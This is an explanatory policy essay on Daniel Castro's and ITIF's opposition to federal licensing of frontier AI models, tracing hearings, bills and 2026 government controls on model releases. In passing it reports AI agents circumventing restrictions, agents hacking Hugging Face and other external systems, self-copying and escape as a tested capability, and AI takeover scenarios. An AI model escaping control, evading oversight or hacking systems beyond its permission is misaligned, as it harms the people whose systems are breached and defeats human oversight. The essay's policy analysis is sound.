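# Daniel Castro's opposition to licensing advanced AI models

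## What licences were proposed in 2023, and who is Daniel Castro?

In May 2023 Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, told a US Senate subcommittee that the government should license the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) models. Two senators, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley, published a plan for such licences that September. Daniel Castro, then vice president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, opposed the idea, as did colleagues at its Center for Data Innovation.

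### What a licence is

A licensing regime for AI requires developers to get government permission before building or releasing certain models, and the government can refuse or withdraw that permission. Registration is weaker because a company must tell the government what it is making and provide any details the law requires, but can carry on without waiting for approval.

Testing shows what a model does, such as how often it invents facts or whether it gives useful help to someone making a weapon. It can be done on its own or as a condition of a licence. In a pre-release review, the government tests a model before the public can use it, either because the law requires it or because the company agrees. In an audit, outsiders check whether a company or model meets a stated standard. Under liability, a company can release a model without permission, but people harmed by the model can sue the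 company.

Senator Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, gave a familiar example of each extreme at the May hearing, according to the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024). He said that people can sue the maker of a ladder that breaks, but that a nuclear power plant needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

Any licensing regime also needs a rule about who must apply. For AI, the usual candidate is a capability threshold, which requires a licence for models above a set level of ability, or above a set level of a proxy for ability, such as the computing power used in training. The threshold is meant to cover only frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time.

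### The hearing of 16 May 2023

Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, and Hawley, its senior Republican, heard three witnesses: Altman, Christina Montgomery of IBM, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a well-known critic of current AI systems. Digital Watch's *Oversight of AI* (2023) contains all three written statements. Altman wrote that the government should consider "a combination of licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing models above "a crucial threshold of capabilities", along with incentives to comply. He also wanted models tested inside and outside the company before release, and the results published.

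The "or" in that sentence left room for a register that didn't require anyone to get permission. Altman left much less room for that in person. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked each witness for two or three reforms in plain English. Altman first proposed a new agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away. His second proposal was a set of safety standards, with specific tests that a model would have to pass before release, such as whether it can copy itself and escape onto outside computers. His third was audits by independent experts. An OpenAI research scientist had already proposed a federal AI safety agency in April, with a name and an acronym, according to Vice's *OpenAI Tells Congress the U.S. Should Create AI 'Licenses'*.

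Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, pressed Altman on which models would need the licence. Altman said the easiest threshold to set would be an amount of computing power, though regulators would have to change it as algorithms became more efficient. He preferred a list of abilities, which would be harder to write but more accurate. When pressed for examples, he offered two off the cuff: the ability to persuade or manipulate people, and the ability to help create new biological agents.

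The first of those, persuasion, is hard to reconcile with something else Altman said. When Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, asked what a licensing scheme would look like, he answered that it was "not for what these models are capable of today" but for the approach to artificial general intelligence, a loose term for AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking. Yet he had already told Hawley that existing models' ability to manipulate and persuade was among his greatest concerns. A persuasion threshold might well have covered GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time.

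Altman was more consistent about which developers the rules should target. He said the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead, while start-ups, independent researchers and open-source projects kept room to work. In this debate, "open-source" mostly means open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Altman also warned against rules that a company like his could handle but a smaller one could not. He later moved away from his support for licensing.

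Marcus instead wanted licensing modelled on the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a new drug may go on sale. A developer would have to make a safety case, an argument that the system's benefits outweigh its harms, and scientifically qualified outsiders would examine it before the developer got a licence. The review would be triggered by the number of users rather than the model's ability. He told the senators that somebody should look hard at a product before it goes to 100 million people, but he saw no need to stop research, or releases to one million or ten million. He also asked for an agency that would monitor products after release and could recall them, and for public money for safety research.

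Marcus made the drug comparison. Kennedy told him he was not sure he agreed with it, and Blumenthal mentioned the FDA only in a list of regulators that had, by his estimate, five failures for every success. Graham and Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, compared AI to nuclear power. Welch said that nobody builds a reactor without a licence, and that an AI system should also require a licence and independent testing. Altman called this "a great analogy". The two comparisons imply licensing at different stages. A reactor needs its licence before construction, which for AI would mean before training, while a regulator modelled on the FDA, as Marcus suggested, would step in once the model existed and its maker wanted to distribute it widely.

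Pillsbury, a law firm that summarised the hearing for its clients, counted Graham, Welch, Richard Durbin and Cory Booker as supporters of a new federal agency. It did not count Hawley, who said agencies "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate". In regulatory capture, a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees instead of the public. Marcus also warned of capture, and said heavy burdens could keep out small competitors and benefit established companies. Hawley suggested instead that Congress could give anyone harmed by generative AI the right to sue. Marcus replied that a lawsuit can take a decade or more, and that existing law has gaps, for instance over mass-produced misinformation.

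Montgomery also opposed a new agency, but for a different reason. IBM wanted rules for particular uses of AI. Her written statement compared AI to a wrench, which can help to assemble a desk or an aeroplane; the rules for those products depend mainly on their use. At the hearing she pointed to existing regulators. Her position was close to sector-specific regulation, in which the agencies that already oversee health, finance and other fields also oversee the AI in them. But when Graham asked whether companies should need a licence to produce these tools, she said "some of them, potentially, yes", and she agreed with Booker that one could imagine needing a specialised agency later.

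### The Blumenthal–Hawley framework

Hawley's doubts about agencies did not keep him from co-sponsoring one. On 8 September 2023 he and Blumenthal announced a "Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act". The Office of Senator Blumenthal (2023) also announced a hearing on it for 12 September, with Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, NVIDIA's chief scientist and the law professor Woodrow Hartzog as witnesses. The text from the Office of Senator Blumenthal has five parts:

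- a licensing regime under an independent oversight body;
- legal accountability for harms, including a right for private citizens to sue and a clarification that Section 230, the law that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post, does not cover AI;
- export controls and sanctions to keep advanced models and hardware from China, Russia and other adversaries;
- transparency, meaning disclosures about training data and accuracy, notice to users that they are dealing with an AI, and watermarks or similar marks on deepfakes;
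- protection for consumers and children, including notice and a right to human review when AI is used in consequential decisions about people.

Any company developing "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models", such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk situations, such as facial recognition, would have to apply for a licence. This covered more than Altman's proposal. He had said the licence was for future systems, while the senators named a model that was already on sale. They also based the requirement partly on how a model is used, so even a simple facial recognition system could need a licence. According to WIRED's *Senators Want ChatGPT-Level AI to Require a Government License* (2023), the plan meant that only companies with a licence could work on models like GPT-4.

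To qualify, a developer would have to register information about its models and maintain programmes for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance, and reporting of adverse incidents. These requirements apply to the company's procedures. The senators did not set a test result a model would have to achieve, whereas Altman had spoken of specific tests a model must pass. They also did not set a numerical threshold or say whether developers would need the licence before training or only before release.

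CSET, a research centre on emerging technology at Georgetown University, was open to licensing but identified the same gap. It argued that no one can license AI developers properly until someone defines the elements of safety and harm that the developers are supposed to address.

The oversight body could audit companies seeking licences and enforce the law against companies whose systems breached privacy, violated civil rights or caused other harms that courts recognise. It would work with other enforcers, and the senators suggested that Congress consider giving state attorneys general the same enforcement powers. It would also report on technical developments and on economic effects such as job losses, and keep a public database of models and serious incidents. The senators did not specify when the body could refuse or revoke a licence, which Graham and Altman had treated as its most important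 power in May. They responded to Hawley's worry about capture by proposing strict conflict-of-interest rules for the body's staff.

### What became of it in Congress

The framework was a plan for a law and had no legal force. Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed legislative proposal ready by the end of 2023, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023). He and Hawley introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) on 29 September 2025, and it went to the Commerce Committee. The bill would have the Secretary of Energy set up an evaluation programme for advanced AI, rather than create an independent licensing body. According to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025), developers would have to take part and could not deploy an advanced model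 in interstate or foreign commerce until it met the bill's safety criteria. That ban would have the same effect as a licensing requirement, at least at the point of release.

Congress had not passed it by the following autumn. *Federal AI Legislative Tracker August 2026* (2026), a selective list of federal AI bills kept by the law firm Steptoe, had one entry under enacted legislation: the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025, which deals with intimate images published without the consent of the person shown. In September 2026 Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill, according to Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026). The same week, Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) relayed a Reuters report on a draft by Senate negotiators that would put a duty of care on AI companies, override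 state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models, a power still being proposed three years after the framework.

### Castro and ITIF

Castro came to AI policy from computer security and government data. He has a degree in foreign service from Georgetown University and a master's in information security technology and management from Carnegie Mellon. According to his ITIF profile, *Daniel Castro*, he audited the IT security of federal agencies for the Government Accountability Office, which examines federal programmes for Congress, and was a visiting scientist at the Software Engineering Institute in Pittsburgh. He joined ITIF in 2007, where he founded and directed the Center for Data Innovation, which works on open data and AI. He also helped advance the OPEN Government Data Act, which President Trump signed in 2019. On 4 May 2026 he became president of ITIF, succeeding Robert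 Atkinson, who had founded it twenty years earlier. In the autumn of 2026 he wrote about AI safety standards, data centres, chip exports and South Korean rules for digital assets.

ITIF is a nonprofit that calls itself nonpartisan. Its stated mission is to develop and promote policies that "accelerate innovation and boost productivity". In its published principles, ITIF describes innovation as "almost always a force for good" and says public policy should nearly always lean towards spurring it. It also holds that growth is usually greatest when businesses, including large corporations, compete under relatively few restrictions. It accepts regulation that serves reasonable public goals while hindering innovation as little as possible, provided the rules do not favour or punish firms for their size. An exemption for start-ups would fail that last test, but a capability threshold could pass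 it on its face, since it applies to any company with a powerful enough model.

A licence that delays a new product until an official approves it is close to a standard example of what an organisation like ITIF exists to oppose. Castro's position is therefore unsurprising, but that is little evidence of whether his arguments are good. ITIF states that its supporters include corporations, charitable foundations and individuals. Its general description of itself doesn't name them or give amounts, so a reader can't tell from it whether any company that would have needed a licence helps fund its work.

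## Why did Castro and his colleagues oppose a federal AI licence?

Castro responded to the hearing on Twitter the same day, 16 May 2023. He wrote that "a one-size-fits-all regulator makes no sense" because AI touches so many complex industries. He added that AI in healthcare differs from AI in transportation, and that a general-purpose regulator "is not going to understand intricacies of different industries". The Washington Examiner (2023) quoted him in an article on the backlash against Altman's proposal. His post opens with the word "First", so he presumably had a second point, but no later post from the thread seems to be on record. The article also included a warning about the cost to start-ups, which came from Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Mercatus Center.

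Hodan Omaar, a senior policy analyst, issued the Center for Data Innovation's formal statement that day. She called the senators' main idea, a national AI regulator that would hand out licences, "seriously flawed". Like Castro, she argued that regulators need to know the industry they oversee. Her reason was that the criteria for harm in consumer finance are very different from those in healthcare. She thought having one agency regulate all AI was as ill-advised as having one agency regulate all human decisions. She also pointed out that the United States never set up a federal internet agency or required every internet company to get a licence, an argument that does not appear in Castro's post.

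ITIF does not appear to have published a response to the framework that Blumenthal and Hawley released that September, though it had at least two good opportunities. Omaar testified to a different Senate subcommittee on 12 September, four days after the framework came out, but her testimony, *The Need for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), mentions neither the framework nor licences. Castro's November briefing to the Senate's AI Insight Forum, *AI: Privacy & Liability* (2023), does not mention licensing AI developers either. CSET did comment on the framework, and its executive director had already told a House committee in June that the country might need a new body "to license AI software".

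### The argument from industry knowledge

Taken together, Castro's post and Omaar's statement suggest an argument like this:

1. People use AI in many industries.
2. What counts as harm, and what prevents it, differs from one industry to another.
3. An agency can regulate AI well only if it understands the industry in which people are using it.
4. No single agency can understand all of those industries.
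5. So no single agency can regulate AI well.

To count against licences, the argument also needs the assumption that a licensing regime requires such an agency.

The second premise is sound for most everyday uses of AI, and Castro's November briefing offers some support for the third. He pointed out that the same language model might run both a customer service chatbot and a healthcare application. Its developer has difficulty foreseeing the risks of each, while the operator, the company that puts the application into use, knows far more about them. Castro was discussing liability for harm, but the reasoning also applies to licensing, because an agency that examined a model before release would have to judge it before most operators had decided what to do with it.

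The third premise fails, though, when the danger is much the same in every industry. Suppose a model can find unknown flaws in an operating system that hospitals, banks and power companies all use. An attacker could use the flaws against any of them. Testing for this ability takes expertise in computer security, and knowing how a hospital works helps very little. A model that can help someone create a biological weapon, one of Altman's own examples, poses a similar problem. Altman had said earlier in 2023 that the worst case was "lights-out for all of us", according to Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI*.

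Dangers of this kind appear in ITIF's own later work. In the Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026), Michelle Lopes Maldonado describes frontier models as a small group that could pose unusually serious risks, such as mass casualties or billion-dollar damage. Her description distinguishes these models by the severity of the risk, regardless of industry. In September 2026, in the Center for Data Innovation's *The Case for Safer AI Without Slowing Progress*, Castro wrote that frontier models had shown they could find and exploit flaws in existing systems. He thought this made a coordinated national cyber defence programme urgent.

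Two months later, in the Center for Data Innovation's *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI* (2026), he supported the federal Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but warned against pauses and "expansive regulations" on model safety and other matters. So he accepts that the government can usefully have general expertise in AI. That makes it harder to argue that a general AI agency couldn't know enough to do its job, at least if the job were testing for a few dangerous abilities.

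The industry argument is much stronger against the broader proposals of 2023. The Blumenthal–Hawley framework, for instance, covered facial recognition, where a mistake in unlocking a phone matters far less than one in a police search. Altman's suggested threshold for persuasion has a similar problem, because a model may use the same ability to persuade people to stop smoking as to persuade them to hand over their savings. Even a licence for frontier models alone would need a workable boundary, and Maldonado warns that a broad one would burden fairly harmless models.

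Scholars disagree along similar lines. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) describes one camp that thinks generative AI brings risks existing regulators are ill-equipped to handle, and another that would rather adapt existing laws. ITIF belongs to the second. *AI Regulation*, a paper hosted by Stanford University, gives that camp some support. It finds that proposed AI rules often fail to match the harm they target, and that reforming other law would sometimes work better. It also warns that the main proposals don't settle who in government should coordinate and enforce the rules. Dividing the work among existing agencies doesn't solve that problem, and probably makes it worse for a danger that falls within no single agency's field.

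### A regulator without a licence

Altman had proposed the agency and the licence together, and Omaar rejected both. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024) treats them separately. Its author, Tom Wheeler, chaired the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) from 2013 to 2017 and oversaw more than three million licences to use the airwaves. The experience turned him against licensing. Broadcast licences originally came with public duties, such as promoting a diversity of voices, but industry pressure gradually eroded these duties, and the licences came to protect their holders.

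Castro also doubted that a licence could contain AI. Because open-weight models were freely available, he expected people to run "pirate AI" without a licence, just as pirate radio stations broadcast without one. The FCC shut down one such station that consisted of a laptop and a transmitter hidden in a Brooklyn attic.

Wheeler nevertheless wanted a new federal agency with expertise in AI and the power to enforce standards on everyone offering AI, including developers far below Altman's threshold. He called Altman's plan "two-thirds of the right idea", since he would keep the agency and the standards but drop the licence. His model was the FCC's certification of devices that give off radio signals. Even Tickle Me Elmo, a battery-powered toy, had to meet the FCC's criteria. The agency didn't need to understand the toy business to check for radio interference, which is the same problem in any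 product.

A government can also require licences without creating a new regulator. Hawley and Blumenthal's 2025 bill requires permission but relies on the existing Department of Energy, so it avoids Omaar's objection to a new regulator. Her comparison with human decisions supports having several regulators, but it doesn't show that licences are a mistake. Governments license some human decision-makers, including doctors and pilots, through a different body for each profession.

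### The internet comparison

Omaar based her argument against the licence itself mainly on the history of the internet. Companies could sell services online without a federal internet licence, and she said that existing regulators adapted to the new risks. Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, took a similar view of AI. In a New York Times article quoted by the Washington Examiner, Khan wrote that AI tools "are not exempt from existing rules" and promised to enforce those rules.

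Blumenthal drew the opposite lesson from the same history. He told the May hearing that Congress had "failed to meet the moment on social media", with results that included toxic content and the exploitation of children. He said Congress had to act on AI before the threats became real. Josh Wallin, responding to the hearing for CNAS (2023), a national security think tank, also wanted regulation that drew on the lessons of social media. Wheeler blamed weak oversight of the early digital economy for lost privacy, less competition and damage to public trust. In his experience, laws written for the industrial age were too often inadequate for digital businesses, which is hard to reconcile with Omaar's claim that regulators adapted.

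Blumenthal's reading is a good argument for acting earlier, but it doesn't justify a licence. An official deciding whether to license a social network in 2004 would have had little idea which harms to test for. The broadcasters in Wheeler's example shed many of their duties while keeping their licences.

In Omaar's comparison, a rule covering every internet company is a poor match for Altman's proposal to license models above a threshold, though it is somewhat closer to the framework that came later. Harm from AI may also come faster. Much of the damage that critics attribute to social media built up over years, and Congress could have stepped in at any point. If a model helped someone release a dangerous pathogen, regulators might have no time to adapt. The comparison therefore works only for someone who already thinks such an event is unlikely enough to leave to existing law.

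### Fear of new technology

Two weeks before the hearing, Grady and Castro (2023) had argued in *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution* that public fear of a new technology follows a predictable cycle of four stages. At first, few people know the technology, and fear is low. Then critics, threatened industries, journalists and politicians spread alarm until it reaches a "height of hysteria". Fear subsides as people use the technology and see its benefits, and eventually the critics move on to something newer. The Center listed the report as further reading below Omaar's statement.

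Their evidence comes from past fears about printed books, recorded sound and film. One newspaper blamed novels for suicide in 1897, and another blamed jazz for murder in 1926. The American musicians' union stopped its members from making records in 1942 because it feared for their jobs, yet live music survived. Herbert Samuel, Britain's home secretary, said in 1916 that films were largely responsible for rising juvenile delinquency, but in 1932 he told Parliament that, on the whole, cinema prevented more crime than it caused.

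Grady and Castro placed generative AI in the second stage. One of their lessons for policymakers was headed "This Time Is Not Different", and they advised governments to pause any new law aimed directly at generative AI until the cycle reached its last stage. In the report, they counted Gary Marcus, who sat beside Altman at the hearing two weeks later, among the "alarmists" who had signed a letter calling for a pause in AI development. Castro repeated the theory in his November briefing and wrote that concerns about AI were "quickly reaching the height of hysteria".

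The history is good evidence that people often exaggerate the dangers of new media, but much weaker evidence about dangerous technologies in general, because all three examples come from the creative industries. People also warned about asbestos and leaded petrol, and they were right. In the second stage, a justified alarm can look just like a false one, with worried experts, dramatic headlines and politicians demanding action. Policymakers can recognise the final stage only in hindsight, so the advice to wait for it gives them no way to tell whether an alarm is justified.

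Grady and Castro concede that some past worries were legitimate, and that some harms were avoided because society and markets adapted. In their examples, the government sometimes helped with this. After a Senate committee hearing, for instance, the musicians' union agreed to wind down its recording ban in return for royalties. Grady and Castro also accept that concerns about age ratings for films have merit. Their examples therefore don't show that things went well because governments stayed out.

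They were also confident partly because they had a low estimate of what the technology could do. They wrote that language models merely "parrot" the data they have seen. By 2026, however, Castro was describing models that could find and exploit security flaws.

Malo Bourgon, head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of disaster from advanced AI, rejected the claim that AI is like earlier technologies. Bourgon (2023), in *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum*, argued that coming general AI systems will be different and that policymakers cannot reuse the approach of the past fifty years. He expected people to lose control of the future to such systems.

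Omaar's submission to the same session in December, *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023), compared fears about AI with the fear that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, might create a black hole and destroy the Earth. But she was more cautious than Grady and Castro, and wrote that the absence of catastrophe was no reason to ignore potential risks. She argued that policymakers would have to contend with the danger because experts disagreed about advanced AI and policymakers couldn't know which of them were right.

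### Extinction estimates and precaution

Castro returned to the subject in his September 2026 article for the Center for Data Innovation. Jacob Coxon had just resigned from the AI company Anthropic, warning that AI could kill everyone. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, had put the chance of that within a decade above 10 per cent. Castro replied that such a number has no empirical basis. He argued that no AI has ever become an autonomous, self-improving agent bent on eliminating people, so there is no record for estimating how often it happens. He added that no tested model exists for converting today's AI abilities into a probability of extinction.

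He then listed what would have to go wrong. An AI system would have to become vastly more capable, have aims that conflict with human interests, and gain enough autonomy and resources to act on them. People would have to fail to detect or contain it. The system would then have to overcome any remaining technical, institutional or physical obstacles. He wrote that researchers had shown some of these steps in controlled settings, but that there was little evidence the full sequence would occur in the real world.

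Requiring several steps lowers the probability of the outcome, but how much depends on how likely each step is. If each of the five steps had a 20 per cent chance, given the ones before it, the whole sequence would have a chance of about 1 in 3,000. At 63 per cent each, the chance would be about 10 per cent, close to Hubinger's figure. The steps also tend to occur together, since a vastly more capable system would probably be better at both gaining resources and avoiding detection. Castro's list covers only an AI acting on its own aims, not people who deliberately use one to cause mass death. These points don't show that 10 per cent is right, but the list can't show that it is too high without some estimate of each step, and Castro argues that nobody has the data to estimate the overall probability reliably.

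Castro also wrote that researchers had documented agents getting around restrictions "in controlled environments". But in July 2026 OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two days after Castro's article, his colleague David Kertai acknowledged in the Center for Data Innovation's *AI Kill Switches Won't Solve the Rogue AI Problem* (2026) that rogue agents had hacked external systems.

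Supporters of precaution can accept almost everything Castro says about the numbers, because people take precautions against house fires without thinking their own house is likely to burn down. A chance of extinction that nobody can estimate can't be assumed to be negligible. Even a 1 in 1,000 chance would mean an expected loss of eight million lives among eight billion people.

That argument needs some limit, or people could use it to stop any technology by telling a frightening story about it. One possible limit is positive evidence of safety, which physicists had for the collider. Cosmic rays had been striking the Earth with even greater energy for billions of years without destroying it. AI developers have no comparable natural experiment. This weakens the comparison both Castro and Omaar drew, though it doesn't show that a disaster is likely.

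Castro thinks uncertainty is a reason for governments and companies to test for dangerous abilities, improve containment and monitoring, and study how to make models reliable, but not a reason to slow development. He argues that more capable AI could help researchers find software flaws and test safeguards, so holding it back could also reduce safety. This is a serious objection to requiring a licence before training, but a weaker one to requiring it only before release, because a company waiting for approval could still use the new model for its own safety research.

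## Would licensing protect incumbents, raise costs and invite regulatory capture?

Castro's post on the day of the hearing was about expertise. Other opponents of a licence argued that it would protect established companies, that small developers couldn't afford it, and that the biggest companies would end up controlling the regulator. Three months earlier, Castro (2023) had advised policymakers on writing AI rules in *Ten Principles for Regulation That Does Not Harm AI Innovation*, so he shares the general concern about cost. But he does not appear to have made any of these three objections to Altman's proposal.

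### What a licence would cost a small company

Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, told the Washington Examiner that a new agency would be "extremely costly for new AI companies and any startups", which might lack the time or cash for the legal process. The newsletter Understanding AI argued the same week that a licensing regime could cement the dominance of Google and OpenAI by making it harder for start-ups to build large general-purpose models.

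The objection depends on licensing costs being about the same for small and large applicants. In an invented example, a licence costs $5 million in lawyers, outside tests and paperwork. That is a quarter of the annual budget of a start-up that spends $20 million a year, but a twentieth of 1 per cent for a company that spends $10 billion. If the decision takes three months, the start-up also spends another $5 million on salaries and computers while it has nothing to sell, whereas the large company still has its older models on the market.

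Altman's proposal addressed this objection by setting the capability threshold so high that small companies would never reach it. Suppose, in the same example, that the licence covers only models that cost at least $500 million to train. The $5 million is then at most 1 per cent of the training cost, and the start-up doesn't pay it at all. Wilson (2024), in *The US Can Win Without Compromising AI Safety*, similarly argues that mandatory safety tests are cheap compared with training, and that training costs are one of the real reasons the industry has so few competitors.

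But a licence also involves waiting, which can cost more than testing. A company that had borrowed the $500 million at 10 per cent a year would pay $12.5 million in interest during a three-month wait, and might lose more than that in sales if a rival released a model first. A company of that size could probably afford this.

Established companies also have large advantages without licensing. Corrigan (2025), in *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, attributes these to their control of computing power, training data, models and distribution channels. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* cites research by MIT and Georgia Tech showing that closed models, whose makers keep the trained parameters private, took about 80 per cent of usage and 96 per cent of revenue. Yet open models are often cheaper and increasingly comparable in performance.

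Licensing can't have caused dominance that arose without it, but it could make that dominance worse. This matters, according to Corrigan, because large firms spend more on research but tend to get less out of it and to improve existing products, while small firms are more likely to release something that disrupts the market. AT&T's Bell Labs invented the answering machine, but the company withheld it for fear of undermining its own business. If a licence kept a challenger out, the public might never know what products it had missed.

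The exemption for small companies works only if the threshold alone determines which models need a license. Blumenthal and Hawley's framework also covered some models because of how they are used, and Mittelsteadt's objection applies fully to that part.

### Open-weight models and ageing thresholds

A high threshold doesn't help people who give powerful models away. Mittelsteadt said licensing could be immensely limiting for the open-source community. The R Street Institute, a libertarian think tank, went further in *Policymakers Should Let Open Source Play a Role in the AI Revolution*, predicting that licensing requirements "would decimate" open-source development.

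Licensing open-weight models is difficult in practice. A company that runs a model on its own computers can monitor users, fix faults and switch the model off if it loses its licence. Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, its developer can do none of this, so a licence that required these things would amount to a ban on releasing the weights. Anyone can also modify the model, and it isn't clear who should then apply for a licence. Supporters of licensing could answer that this is why a powerful open-weight model needs a check before release, when refusing a licence can still have some effect. That seems right, though an American licence would not bind developers in China.

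Thresholds also go out of date. Michelle Lopes Maldonado of the Center for Data Innovation described the best-known example in August 2026. In 2023 the Biden administration set a threshold of 10^26 operations, the number of calculations used to train a model, which no model on the market had then crossed. Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, was the first to cross it, in February 2025. The research group Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models above the threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. California, New York and Illinois have since put the same number into law.

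A dangerous model can also stay below the threshold. In distillation, developers train a small model to imitate a large one, and get much of the large model's ability with a fraction of the computing power. Newer reasoning models do much of their computing when they answer a question, which a count of training operations doesn't include. Maldonado, writing about laws that require reports and audits rather than permission, calls the burden on harmless models above the threshold a "compliance tax". A badly placed threshold would do more damage in a licensing regime, because developers of harmless models above it couldn't release them without official approval.

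California applies its strictest rules only to frontier developers with at least $500 million in revenue. This directly protects start-ups, but a small company with a very dangerous model would be exempt. ITIF would also have trouble accepting the revenue threshold, given its principle on firm size. The European Union sets a lower computing threshold of 10^25 operations, but lets a developer argue that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones.

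Maldonado prefers a definition based on the relevant abilities and updated regularly. This would fit the purpose better than counting operations. But someone would have to test a model to find out whether the rule applied, so even developers who turned out to be exempt might have to pay for tests.

### What Altman's request proves about capture

A regulator of frontier AI could be captured without bribery, because it would depend on the leading companies for technical information and for staff who understand the models. Those companies would deal with the regulator every week, while members of the public rarely would and companies not yet founded couldn't. Officials might gradually come to define safe practice as what the leading companies already do. Capture is more serious under licensing than under an ordinary rule, because a licensing agency decides who may enter the market.

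Some critics saw early signs of regulatory capture in the industry's own requests. Jai Ramaswamy, chief legal officer of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wrote that large technology companies had used the Senate's AI forums to promote licensing structures that would largely cut out competitors. The firm's co-founder Ben Horowitz said in an interview for Axios' *AI startups and academics get louder in D.C.* (2024) that parts of President Biden's 2023 order on AI were "stunningly obviously regulatory capture", although the order did not require licences. Andreessen Horowitz has its own interest in the issue because it invests in start-ups.

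Altman's request for licensing is weak evidence of his motives, because a chief executive might make it out of sincere fear of the technology or to keep rivals out. Incumbents were also divided, with IBM opposing a new agency at the same hearing.

Altman's next appearance before Congress, in May 2025, leaves his motive for seeking a licence unclear. Goldman (2025) reports in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S.* that he asked for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down". He said little about AI safety, which had come up dozens of times in his 2023 comments. It is odd that he stopped asking for a licence if he had wanted one to shut out competitors, since OpenAI could still have afforded it more easily than most. It is also odd if he had wanted one because the models were dangerous, since they had become more capable.

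The change does fit what OpenAI needed at the time. The hearing was about competition with China, and Altman wanted more chips, energy and data centres. By September 2026 he had changed his position again and expressed support for slowing frontier development, as Castro noted in his article for the Center for Data Innovation. Castro wrote that the expertise of the executives who took this view was "worth considering", but that their position was "hardly new".

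Whether a licence would lead to regulatory capture depends more on where the agency gets its staff and information, and on whether outsiders can see and challenge its decisions, than on Altman's motives. Even a sincere proposal could produce an agency that the industry later captures.

### Government control of releases in 2026

For three years, people argued about a licensing agency that didn't exist. Then, in April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding weaknesses in software, and the federal government began to intervene in model releases without a licensing law.

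Kevin Hassett of the White House National Economic Council suggested that AI systems should be "proven safe" before release, as the FDA requires for drugs, though the White House later softened this. According to a summary in Vocolife's *AI Pre-Approval*, the Center for Data Innovation replied in an article that requiring pre-approval would slow innovation without making models safer. That article seems to be the closest ITIF has come to commenting on the year's events. Neither Castro nor his colleagues appear to have published a response to the export controls or the unpublished review framework that followed.

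On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order to create a voluntary pre-release review. According to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their ability to attack computer systems. A developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model more widely, starting with "trusted partners" whom the government helps to select. Trump included a clause saying that the order did not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", but Levi and colleagues warned that companies that stayed out might be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts.

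Ten days later, the Commerce Department issued an export control directive that required Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two most capable models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Duque (2026) notes in *Anthropic's Mythos ban exposes AI regulation's fault lines* that this included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Graylin and Rosenwasser recount that the company couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it shut off the models for everyone.

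The two sides disagreed about the reason. The department cited a possible "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards, but Duque found that the paperwork did not specify the national security problem. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, officials blamed the company's conduct, while Anthropic said the technique had found only a few minor, known vulnerabilities. The department lifted the controls on 30 June (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), so the models had been offline for 18 days. Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls, later told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that none was required (S&P Global, 2026).

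Adam Conner writes in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that OpenAI then gave GPT-5.6 only a limited preview on 26 June because the government had asked it to. Altman called this "bad news". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI for a broad launch. Later that month, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) described officials deciding which companies could use new models early, which Anthropic and OpenAI had previously decided themselves. A White House official denied that the government approves releases.

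The administration finished its review framework at the start of August and showed it to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a few other large companies, but would not publish it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reported some of its contents. The review reportedly covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that present national security risks, but a person familiar with the briefing said officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". Several officials from different parts of the government, rather than a single agency, would carry out the review. Open-weight models were exempt, though officials told the companies they were considering extending the review to cover them, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*.

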